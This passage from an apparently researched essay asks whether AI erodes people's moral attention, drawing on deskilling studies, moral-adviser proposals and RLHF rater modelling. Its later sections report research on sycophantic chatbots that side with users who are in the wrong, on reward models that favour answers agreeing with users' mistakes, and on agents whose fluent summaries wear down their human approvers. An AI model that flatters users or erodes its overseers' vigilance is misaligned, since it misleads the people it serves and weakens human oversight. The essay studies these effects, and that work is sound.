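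Some of the drop may have been chance. The highest starting rate at any centre, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 points, and an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.062 per procedure, then 0.063), but these were too rare for a small change to show up.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the effect might not last. The doctors were working without AI that day, but they would have it back within days. They may have kept a habit of relying on it, which they might have lost if the AI had been removed permanently.

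### After the AI has gone

A Norwegian trial tested this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
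|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The last phase came an average of four months after the AI phase for the experienced doctors and six months after it for the others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop was real but fades once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival teams.

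The trial is reassuring, but less so than the table suggests. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Some doctors disliked its sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues think the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it properly. If they never relied on it, their results can't show how relying on AI affects doctors. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, but they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of unaided skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a drop of roughly five points, not much smaller than the Polish one.

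*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because the hospital was still using AI in its other rooms, though doctors can improve for many reasons over three years.

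*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors detected large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the AI, and the cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Still, the warning matters to anyone who counts moral concerns on a ward, because a nurse could raise as many queries as ever about discharge plans, but more about transport and fewer about whether the patient is frightened.

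### Giving up sooner

Researchers in the colonoscopy studies could not randomly assign which doctors were exposed to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them answers on request. They then lost access to it without warning and had three more problems to work on alone. A control group did all 15 without help. Participants could skip problems, and they lost no money for skipped or wrong answers.

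The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour. These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone faced alone:

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
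| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. The second experiment is more trustworthy than the first, which excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems. Weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers, while weak participants without it were dropped. The second experiment used a short test before anyone had the AI, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6.

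In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group. The two kinds of user had done about equally well at the start. But they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may be more diligent anyway.

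These results don't show that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, so it may have improved while the AI group stayed the same. Skipping looks more like a change in motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes working alone feel slower and harder than before. They tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

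Giving up on a problem is different from failing to notice it, since someone who skips a fraction problem has seen it. But noticing can also take persistence. The nurse in the discharge example may at first notice only that the 84-year-old woman has gone quiet, and has to keep wondering why. If the nurse has become used to instant answers, she may assume the woman is tired and move on.

### Skills that people are still learning

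*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who already have a skill from those still forming it. The same person can be both, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar code library. The paper argues that learners develop a skill partly through the effortful parts of a task, so an assistant that removes the effort may also remove the learning.

The best-known test of this took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students who practised mathematics with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot designed to guide them without giving away the answer. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

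*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the guided tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, who had never had it. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools worked very well.

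The same can happen to adults. Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that those who had used it averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67 per cent for the others. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This finding is the most relevant to noticing, although the engineers knew from the quiz that there was an error to find.

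Other workers seem to have learned from AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them software that suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The gains were largest among newer and less skilled agents, and newer agents began to communicate more like the best ones. When the software went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement, though this evidence is only suggestive because the outages weren't a planned experiment.

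Tsipursky's explanation is that an agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then has to handle the next customer, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. No study has directly compared these two ways of using AI, but the explanation fits the results for the guided tutor and for the people who asked for hints.

Among these studies of skills that people already have, the longest exposure was to an automated system that didn't use AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a more realistic test of lasting loss than the three-month colonoscopy study or the 15-minute fractions study. But forgetting the steps of a procedure is different from failing to notice that a payment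 looks wrong.

### What clinicians fear

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses in the United States said they were concerned about deskilling. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed only 203 doctors and 152 nurses, in March 2026, so the gap between the two professions could easily be due to chance.

Lenharo says these clinicians worry about losing their own skills, but the published question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?" A senior nurse could answer "very" out of worry for her students. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells reference tools that clinicians use to check medical information.

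Clinicians' fear of deskilling does not show that they have lost any skill. They may have noticed themselves hesitating over something they used to do easily, or they may have read about the Polish study, and the survey cannot show which. Reporting no worry would not have shown that their skills were intact either, since people cannot report what they miss. In the same survey, 73 per cent of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without looking it up, so many must have been both worried about deskilling and confident in their own judgment.

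The fear of losing a skill may still be useful, because it gives a nurse a reason to keep practising. In Wolters Kluwer (2026), 77 per cent of clinicians said they double-check AI answers, though people probably overstate how much they check.

### Is a frightened patient like a growth in the bowel?

Several writers have applied these findings to work with people. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* takes the Polish study as a warning that diagnostic aids could make psychologists less vigilant. El Tarhouny and Farghaly argue that people who learn with explicit cues do well when familiar prompts guide them and worse without them. Moral problems usually arrive without cues, so if they are right, moral attention should be among the first things to suffer. Both papers are making predictions, and Tsipursky is more cautious. Responding to a claim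 that handing work to AI could weaken moral reasoning, he says that showing lasting moral harm requires testing people without the tool.

Good reasons support the comparison. The doctor and the nurse both have to pick out something that matters from a great deal that doesn't, and they fail by missing it. Both need to know what normal looks like, and both can pay less attention if they believe something else is monitoring.

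That last similarity depends on what the AI does. The Polish software looked for the same thing the doctors did, so they could reasonably let it share the work. A nurse has less reason to expect an AI that drafts discharge plans to notice when a patient is afraid. If the hospital added a feature that flagged distressed patients, her position would be much closer to the doctors', and she might be less watchful when it was off.

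The lack of a clear right answer also weakens the comparison, since a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma but not that a silence meant fear. The difference in how quickly people learn of their mistakes is smaller than it seems, because a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out until the patient develops cancer years later. But endoscopy centres record detection rates, which allowed Budzyń and colleagues to find the drop. Without a similar record of what nurses notice, nothing would prompt anyone to correct a decline.

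Emotion might protect moral attention, since a patient's distress can move a nurse in a way that an adenoma on a screen does not move a doctor. But feelings fade with repetition, as they did for Gioia at Ford and for the nurses Chambliss watched. If AI takes over some of a nurse's contact with distressing cases, she gets less practice at recognising them, which could make her notice less, but she may also become less hardened to them and so notice more. No study has measured which effect is larger.

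People also start learning to read faces in infancy, so a few months of using AI at work seem unlikely to undo the habit. Long experience did not obviously protect the Polish doctors, but they could not practise colonoscopy outside work, as people can with reading faces. Knowledge gained only on the job is probably more vulnerable, such as knowing that a patient who keeps asking to stay may be afraid of the person she is going to live with.

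An experienced nurse already has that knowledge, and the colonoscopy studies are only weak evidence that she would lose it permanently. A student who has worked from AI drafts since her first week may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin's engineers similarly finished their code without learning to find its faults. The evidence about learners is stronger and comes from randomised trials, but it concerns mathematics and programming. If AI does lasting harm to moral attention, beginners are the most likely to suffer it.

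Hospitals could look for both kinds of harm when their software fails, as the researchers did with the customer support agents. During an outage, nurses have to write discharge plans themselves, and a reviewer could check whether those plans mention patients' worries as often as plans did before the hospital adopted the AI. Outages are hectic, so a poor result might reflect only the disruption. A ward that gave up the software would be a better test. If its experienced nurses rarely mentioned patients' worries in the first week but often did by the third month, they had only been out of the habit. Nurses who had trained on the software would have no earlier standard to return to, so the ward would have to compare them with colleagues who learned without it.

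## Can AI help people notice more?

People miss a great deal without AI, although the worries so far are based on the assumption that they notice well. The television viewers in Jordan's review mentioned about a third of the ethical issues in a news story they had just watched. An AI that pointed out neglected interests might help people notice more, and several philosophers have proposed building one.

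### The man in the doorway

The best-known evidence that people pass by someone in need comes from Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some were to talk about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men pass by a traveller whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to help. An assistant told some students that they were late, sent others straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The researchers had placed a man in a doorway along the route, where he sat slumped, coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

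Of the 40 students, 16 offered help, counting any who only told someone else about him. The rate was 63 per cent among students with time to spare, 45 per cent among those sent straight over and 10 per cent among those who were late.

Darley and Batson also interviewed the students afterwards. Almost all the hurried ones remembered the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help, but often they had not realized this as they walked past. Some had not seen the scene "as an occasion for an ethical decision". Others arrived anxious, apparently torn between the man and the assistant who was waiting for them. Hurry seems to have stopped some students from noticing and others from acting, but the published rates don't separate the two groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out, it is hard to believe that anyone who didn't notice the man's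 need reasonably put their appointment first, which some philosophers suggest the late students may have done.

The groups were very small. The percentages imply that five of eight unhurried students stopped, along with ten of 22 in the middle group and one of the ten who were late. If two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have risen from 10 to 30 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against resting conclusions on a few such studies, but considers the broader finding that minor features of a situation can strongly affect behaviour to be well supported.

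Research on time pressure itself is less consistent. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* (Zha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which hurried adults became more cooperative and others in which they became more selfish. Its own experiment tested 153 children aged four to six. Those who had just heard that their ride was about to leave were less helpful when an adult spilled some crayons. The adult said "Oh no!" in front of the children, so the result is probably more about helping than noticing.

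In the seminary experiment, 10 of the 19 students preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 6 of the 21 others. Many people remember the experiment for showing that the topic made no difference, but *Good Samaritans in experiments*, an online critique, argues that a sample this small cannot show that. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points fewer helpers among students with the Good Samaritan topic to 54 more.

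The parable was a general reminder to care about strangers, much like an instruction on a hospital form for nurses to consider the patient's wishes. Nobody asked the students, as they walked, whether the man was all right. Software could prompt a nurse with that sort of question about a particular patient.

### What an AI could add

The information a nurse needs is often scattered across a patient's notes. One night nurse may have recorded that the 84-year-old asked to stay another week, another that she asked again, and a physiotherapist that she would not get out of bed after her nephew's visit. Nobody on a busy ward has time to read two weeks of notes on every patient, but an AI can do it in seconds and put the three remarks side by side. It could also check every patient's notes this way, including those of patients whose distress staff tend to overlook because of the stereotypes that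 Murdoch neglected. Models learn from human writing and can pick up the same stereotypes, so a hospital would have to test whether its system did any better than its staff.

An AI can use only the information it receives. If nobody wrote down that the woman goes quiet when her nephew visits, the software cannot flag it, and only the nurse who was in the room can bring it up.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 discharge plans include 5 with a hidden moral problem, and that the AI flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag four plans with a real problem and nine or ten without one. Nurses who find that most flags are false may stop reading them. But if checking a flag takes a two-minute chat with a patient, 14 chats may be worthwhile to find four people in trouble.

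### An adviser and a questioner

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser". The user would tell it which values and principles she holds. It would gather the facts of a case and recommend the option that best fits those values. She could reject the recommendation. They modelled the adviser on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent, but the adviser would apply the user's own standards.

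Such an adviser might counter ethical fading. Palazzo and colleagues describe people who still hold their values but cannot access them under pressure. If a nurse had told the adviser in a calm moment that she cares more about a patient's wishes than about freeing a bed, it could remind her when a plan conflicted with those wishes. However, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) doubt that developers would or should build advisers tailored to each user. One difficulty is that an adviser based on a callous user's values would give callous advice.

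Savulescu and Hannah Maslen had earlier proposed an AI that would also monitor conditions that impair moral judgment, such as lack of sleep, and warn the user about them. Such a warning might have helped the seminary students who were running late, though they already knew they were in a hurry.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued in 2020 that this kind of adviser leaves its user too passive. Once she has stated her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice, and nothing prompts her to question those values. They proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would ask questions and supply relevant facts, but leave the conclusion to her. It might ask the nurse what she means by a "safe" discharge, what evidence she has that the patient agrees with the plan, and whether she would accept the same reasoning about her own mother.

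Both proposals are mainly about judging well, the second component in Rest's model. A nurse who has missed the patient's fear would have no reason to consult either tool. The tools could help her notice it only if the hospital ran them on every plan, whether or not she asked. She would then get questions about dozens of patients a week, most of whom are content to go home.

### Being told and learning to see

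One objection to all such tools is that being told what matters is different from learning to see it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a person who takes a moral claim on trust may know that it is true without understanding why, and she would need that understanding to judge the next case. If an app had told M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, that her daughter-in-law was refreshingly simple, M could have repeated the phrase and gone on finding her tiresome.

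People often learn to see things because somebody tells them where to look. If a senior nurse asks a student, "Did you notice her face when he came in?", the student may look for that herself next time. An AI's message could direct attention in the same way, depending on its wording. A nurse could copy "Patient may be afraid of nephew" into the plan without leaving her desk, but "The patient has asked twice to stay. Has anyone asked her why?" gives the nurse a reason to go back to the bedside.

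Vallor thought that technology could build moral skill, and the second message might be one way to do that. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test nurses again after the messages stopped.

The objection also matters less to the patient than to the nurse. If a flag leads someone to ask the 84-year-old about her nephew, the patient benefits even if the nurse learns nothing. The nurse's skill matters for the patients whose troubles the AI misses.

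### Do people trust moral advice from AI?

An AI's advice can help people notice something only if they pay attention to it. Myers and Everett investigated how much people trust moral advice from AI in four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice, supposedly from humans or AI systems, about whether to sacrifice one person to save more. Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They particularly distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever produces the best overall result. They also expected AI to give such advice. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human.

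People seem to like AI's moral advice better when they don't know where it came from. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared pairs of short explanations of why something was or was not wrong, such as wearing a ripped T-shirt to one's mother's funeral. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair and a person had written the other. Without knowing this, participants generally rated GPT-4's as more virtuous and trustworthy. When they were then told that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it about 80 per cent of the time.

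The two sets of results are compatible, because people may dislike the idea of an AI adviser and still find its reasons convincing. As in the earlier advice studies, participants already had a moral question to consider. *Nurses’ ethical leadership, artificial intelligence, and moral sensitivity activation* (2025) covers both moral sensitivity and AI, but it examines what shapes nurses' perception of AI, not whether AI changes what they notice about patients.

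### An AI in the discussion

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether AI can widen what people consider. In this experiment, 217 university students discussed in groups of three whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups, the third member was secretly a chatbot based on GPT-5, which was either supportive, looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning what the others said.

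Students made more claims that they backed with reasons and qualified when they had the supportive chatbot than students in all-human groups did. Those with the contrarian chatbot drew on a modestly wider range of moral considerations. Final decisions rarely changed and depended mainly on students' initial views.

The wider range of moral concerns is the most relevant result, because a student who starts talking about fairness as well as harm may have noticed something new. But the researchers measured that range partly by counting words associated with different concerns, and a student can pick up a word from a chatbot without noticing much more in the situation. They also told everyone that the car posed a dilemma, and they did not test whether the students noticed more in later discussions without the chatbot.

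### Chatbots that take the user's side

Jin and colleagues designed their chatbots to improve a discussion, but the chatbots people use for personal advice often flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so current rates may differ.

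In one example that The Decoder quotes from the study, someone asked whether it was all right that they had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Someone who had half noticed a problem and asked about it could come away thinking that the park was at fault.

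Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants got either flattering replies, which endorsed what they had done, or critical ones, which did not. The percentages show how people who got flattering replies differed from those who got critical ones:

| What participants did | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
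| Imagined a dispute and read a reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined a dispute and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones. The researchers measured all this straight away, so they could not say how long the effects lasted or whether anyone with a real dispute went on to apologise.

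Flattering replies may affect what people notice by leaving out the other person. These replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. A man who describes a quarrel with his sister to such a chatbot may read a lot about his own feelings and nothing about hers. The researchers treat this explanation as exploratory because they did not test the effect of changing only how much a reply included about the other person.

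The experiments had no group that received neutral replies or no replies, so flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, criticism may have made them more willing, or both may have happened. If criticism made people at all more willing, the same data would support the case for AI, because a chatbot would have helped them see their own part in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

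In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. The aversion that Myers and Everett found may affect which adviser people choose more than how much its advice sways them. People also rated flattering replies higher than critical ones and were 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A company that designs its chatbot around user ratings is likely to make it more flattering.

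### Which designs does the evidence favour?

The best-supported choice is for a chatbot not to automatically endorse a user's conduct when someone else is involved. Three preregistered experiments support this, although they measured people's willingness to make amends, not what they noticed. Changing the chatbot's tone would probably not be enough, since warm and neutral versions of the replies had similar effects on people's judgments. The chatbot could also ask what the sister would say about the quarrel. This is promising, but the only evidence for it is the exploratory finding about what flattering replies leave out.

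Evidence from other skills favours giving hints or questions instead of answers. Students who used Bastani's guided tutor avoided the losses that came with the ordinary chatbot. This is good evidence about learning mathematics. It also gives some reason to expect that a Socratic assistant would harm moral attention less than one that gives advice, though it doesn't show that questions make anyone notice more.

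Designers can also ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, in an experiment on food choices with 199 participants. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. Deciding first does not fully protect people's judgment, since participants in Wolff's last study had already answered each dilemma and still often changed their minds when the advice opposed them.

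A nurse could write down anything that worries her about a patient before opening the AI's draft plan. She would then have to think about the patient for herself, and the hospital could use these notes to compare what its nurses notice unaided from year to year. Nobody has tested this on moral problems, and a nurse with six plans to finish might write "none" each time.

The case for general reminders is weaker. The parable's effect on the seminary students was uncertain, and the Ten Commandments experiment failed to replicate. A flag about a particular patient seems more promising, but a hospital should try it on a few wards first and count the false alarms.

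The seminary experiment also suggests that giving people more time would help, although its sharpest contrast comes from only 18 students. AI drafts could give a nurse more time if they save her ten minutes on each plan and the hospital lets her spend those minutes with patients. If the hospital gives her more patients instead, she will be as rushed as before.

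## What follows for people who supply AI systems with value judgments?

A value input is any point at which human value judgments enter an AI system, such as when someone rates its answers or approves its actions. Each one depends on somebody noticing what matters. A nurse who overlooks a patient's fear fails that patient, but if she is just as inattentive when she supplies a value input, she could affect people she will never meet. Nobody has tested whether heavy AI use makes the people who supply these judgments notice less, but we can work out what would follow if it did.

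### Raters, authors, users and approvers

Raters are the best-known source of value judgments for AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model on examples of good responses. Raters then compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these choices to score any answer. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the method assumes raters can recognise a good answer. To pass on a moral judgment, a rater has to notice what is wrong with an answer, often without any hint that something is wrong.

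People who write principles for an AI have to notice a kind of problem earlier than raters do, before any answer contains it. They write a document, sometimes called a constitution, and an AI evaluator judges answers against it, replacing some or all of the raters. A broad principle such as "respect the wishes of everyone affected" covers cases the writers never imagined, but the evaluator has to recognise those cases. According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers now often train models on examples generated from such documents, while human feedback still plays a central role. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how AI companies' rules differ. OpenAI has some rules that neither developers nor users can override, and Anthropic combines fixed "hard constraints" with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers change how strictly its Gemini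 models filter harassment or sexual content, but always blocks certain core harms.

Users supply values whenever they tell an AI what they want. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. The draft may not express what that person values. Someone who had never noticed that the forest mattered would have had nothing to tell the AI. Users also give feedback by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which companies can use in training.

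AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and stop to ask a person's permission for some of them. That person has to foresee whom an action might harm, perhaps dozens of times a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Companies often judge their agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object, so a careless approval can count as a success.

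If AI weakens moral attention only while people are using it, some of these inputs would be more at risk than others. Approvers always have the AI's proposal in front of them, and raters spend their working day reading AI answers, but authors can turn the AI off and write without it. If the effect lasts, it would affect all of these people even when they work without AI, so a developer would have to find other people or help these ones regain the skill.

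### What happens when raters miss a flaw

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to plan the first month after his 84-year-old aunt moves in with him. Answer A is clear and thorough. It covers her tablets, her physiotherapy and who will keep her bank card, but never suggests asking her what she wants. Answer B is patchier but starts with her wishes. Say A is better than B by 1 on general quality, and its moral flaw has a weight of 2.

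The standard model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference in value between two answers into the probability that a rater will prefer the first. It uses the logistic function, s:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a rater who notices the flaw, A is worth 1 − 2 = −1 relative to B, so she prefers A with probability s(−1) = 0.27. A rater who misses it prefers A with probability s(1) = 0.73. If 80 per cent of raters notice the flaw, A wins 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73, or 36 per cent of comparisons. If only 40 per cent notice, A wins 55 per cent.

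Training then exaggerates the result. In the ideal case, it multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table assumes that λ is 0.25, that the model originally wrote A and B equally often, and that the reward model has learned from other comparisons how much reward to give for A's general quality.

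| Raters who notice the flaw | Comparisons A wins | Penalty learned for the flaw | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 2.00 | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 1.57 | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 40% | 55% | 0.81 | 68% |
| 0% | 73% | 0 | 98% |

When fewer than half of the raters notice the flaw, training rewards the flawed answer, A. The flaw still counts against A unless everybody misses it, but not enough to outweigh A's polish. Even when 80 per cent notice, the learned penalty is too small, so a more polished answer with the same flaw could win when a fully attentive group would have narrowly rejected it.

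The turning point is exactly half only because the flaw weighs twice as much as A's advantage in quality. It would be 38 per cent for a flaw of weight 3 and 65 per cent for one of weight 1.5. The example also assumes that everyone who notices the flaw gives it the same weight, and that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly.

When there are many possible answers, training may not favour flawed ones even if they win most comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, under gentle training, the outcome depends on the average log-odds across pairs of answers, so one lopsided result can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose flawed answers win 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs, but only 1 per cent in a tenth because the flaw there is obvious. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly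 negative and the flawed answers score lower overall. A few obviously flawed answers may therefore offer some protection against subtler ones.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on questions in which the user had a fact wrong. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch then produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others. This supports the claim that a skewed reward leads to skewed behaviour. But the mistakes were factual, and the people whose ratings trained these models may have noticed such mistakes and still preferred the friendlier answer.

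### Why more raters may not help

Using a large group of raters averages out their random errors but not the errors they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show this for raters who become distressed by their work. In one illustration, 20 per cent of judgments come from raters in a changed state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall result shifts by 3 points, no matter how many raters take part. If many raters failed to notice the same thing, that would bias the result in the same way.

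Raters who work for the same company under similar conditions may also resemble one another. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. With so few, the margin of error is large. If 60 per cent of raters generally notice the flaw in the aunt's plan, A should win 45 per cent of comparisons but could easily win more than half by chance. Nobody has measured the correlation among real raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the whole mechanism as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation.

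A developer may be unable to detect the problem from the ratings. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) shows that once biased evaluators are the majority in some context, the feedback looks exactly as it would if the honest and biased groups had swapped places. In the example, a 55 per cent win for A might mean that most raters missed the aunt's wishes, or that they considered her wishes and still thought A was better.

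The developer needs outside evidence to tell these apart. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person overseeing it catches them. A developer could also slip in pairs of answers with a moral flaw that patients or relatives have already identified, then ask raters to explain their choices. The developer would have to do this regularly and without warning, and would learn only about the kinds of flaws somebody had thought to plant.

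### How a missed flaw could spread

If raters miss the flaw in A, the trained model writes more plans like it. Thousands of people then read sensible-looking plans for elderly relatives that never mention asking the relative. Some of them may come to think such plans are complete. When these people later click thumbs-up, write instructions, approve actions or work as raters, the next model learns from them.

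This loop fades or grows depending on how strongly each round affects the next. Suppose noticing falls by 10 percentage points, the resulting model causes a further fall of 5 points, the next model causes a fall of 2.5, and so on. The total fall approaches a limit of 20 points. If each fall is instead as large as the one before, noticing keeps declining until it almost disappears.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for approvals. An alert person might question an agent's plan, while a tired one accepts it if the explanation is fluent. If developers treat both approvals as signs of success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approver less careful. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." This is a position paper, and the evidence it reviews is mostly about factual errors, programming and critical thinking.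 They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop between one AI and many users. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. In the model, a group settles on a false belief when the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Real people also check facts and learn from experience outside the loop, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how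 far that would counteract the effect.

They looked for signs of the loop in more than 800,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time among people using GPT-4, but widened among people using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, diversity turned downward after all three model updates they could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. It is also only indirect evidence about moral attention, because people may write about fewer topics without becoming less likely to notice a moral problem in any of them.

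### Losing influence gradually

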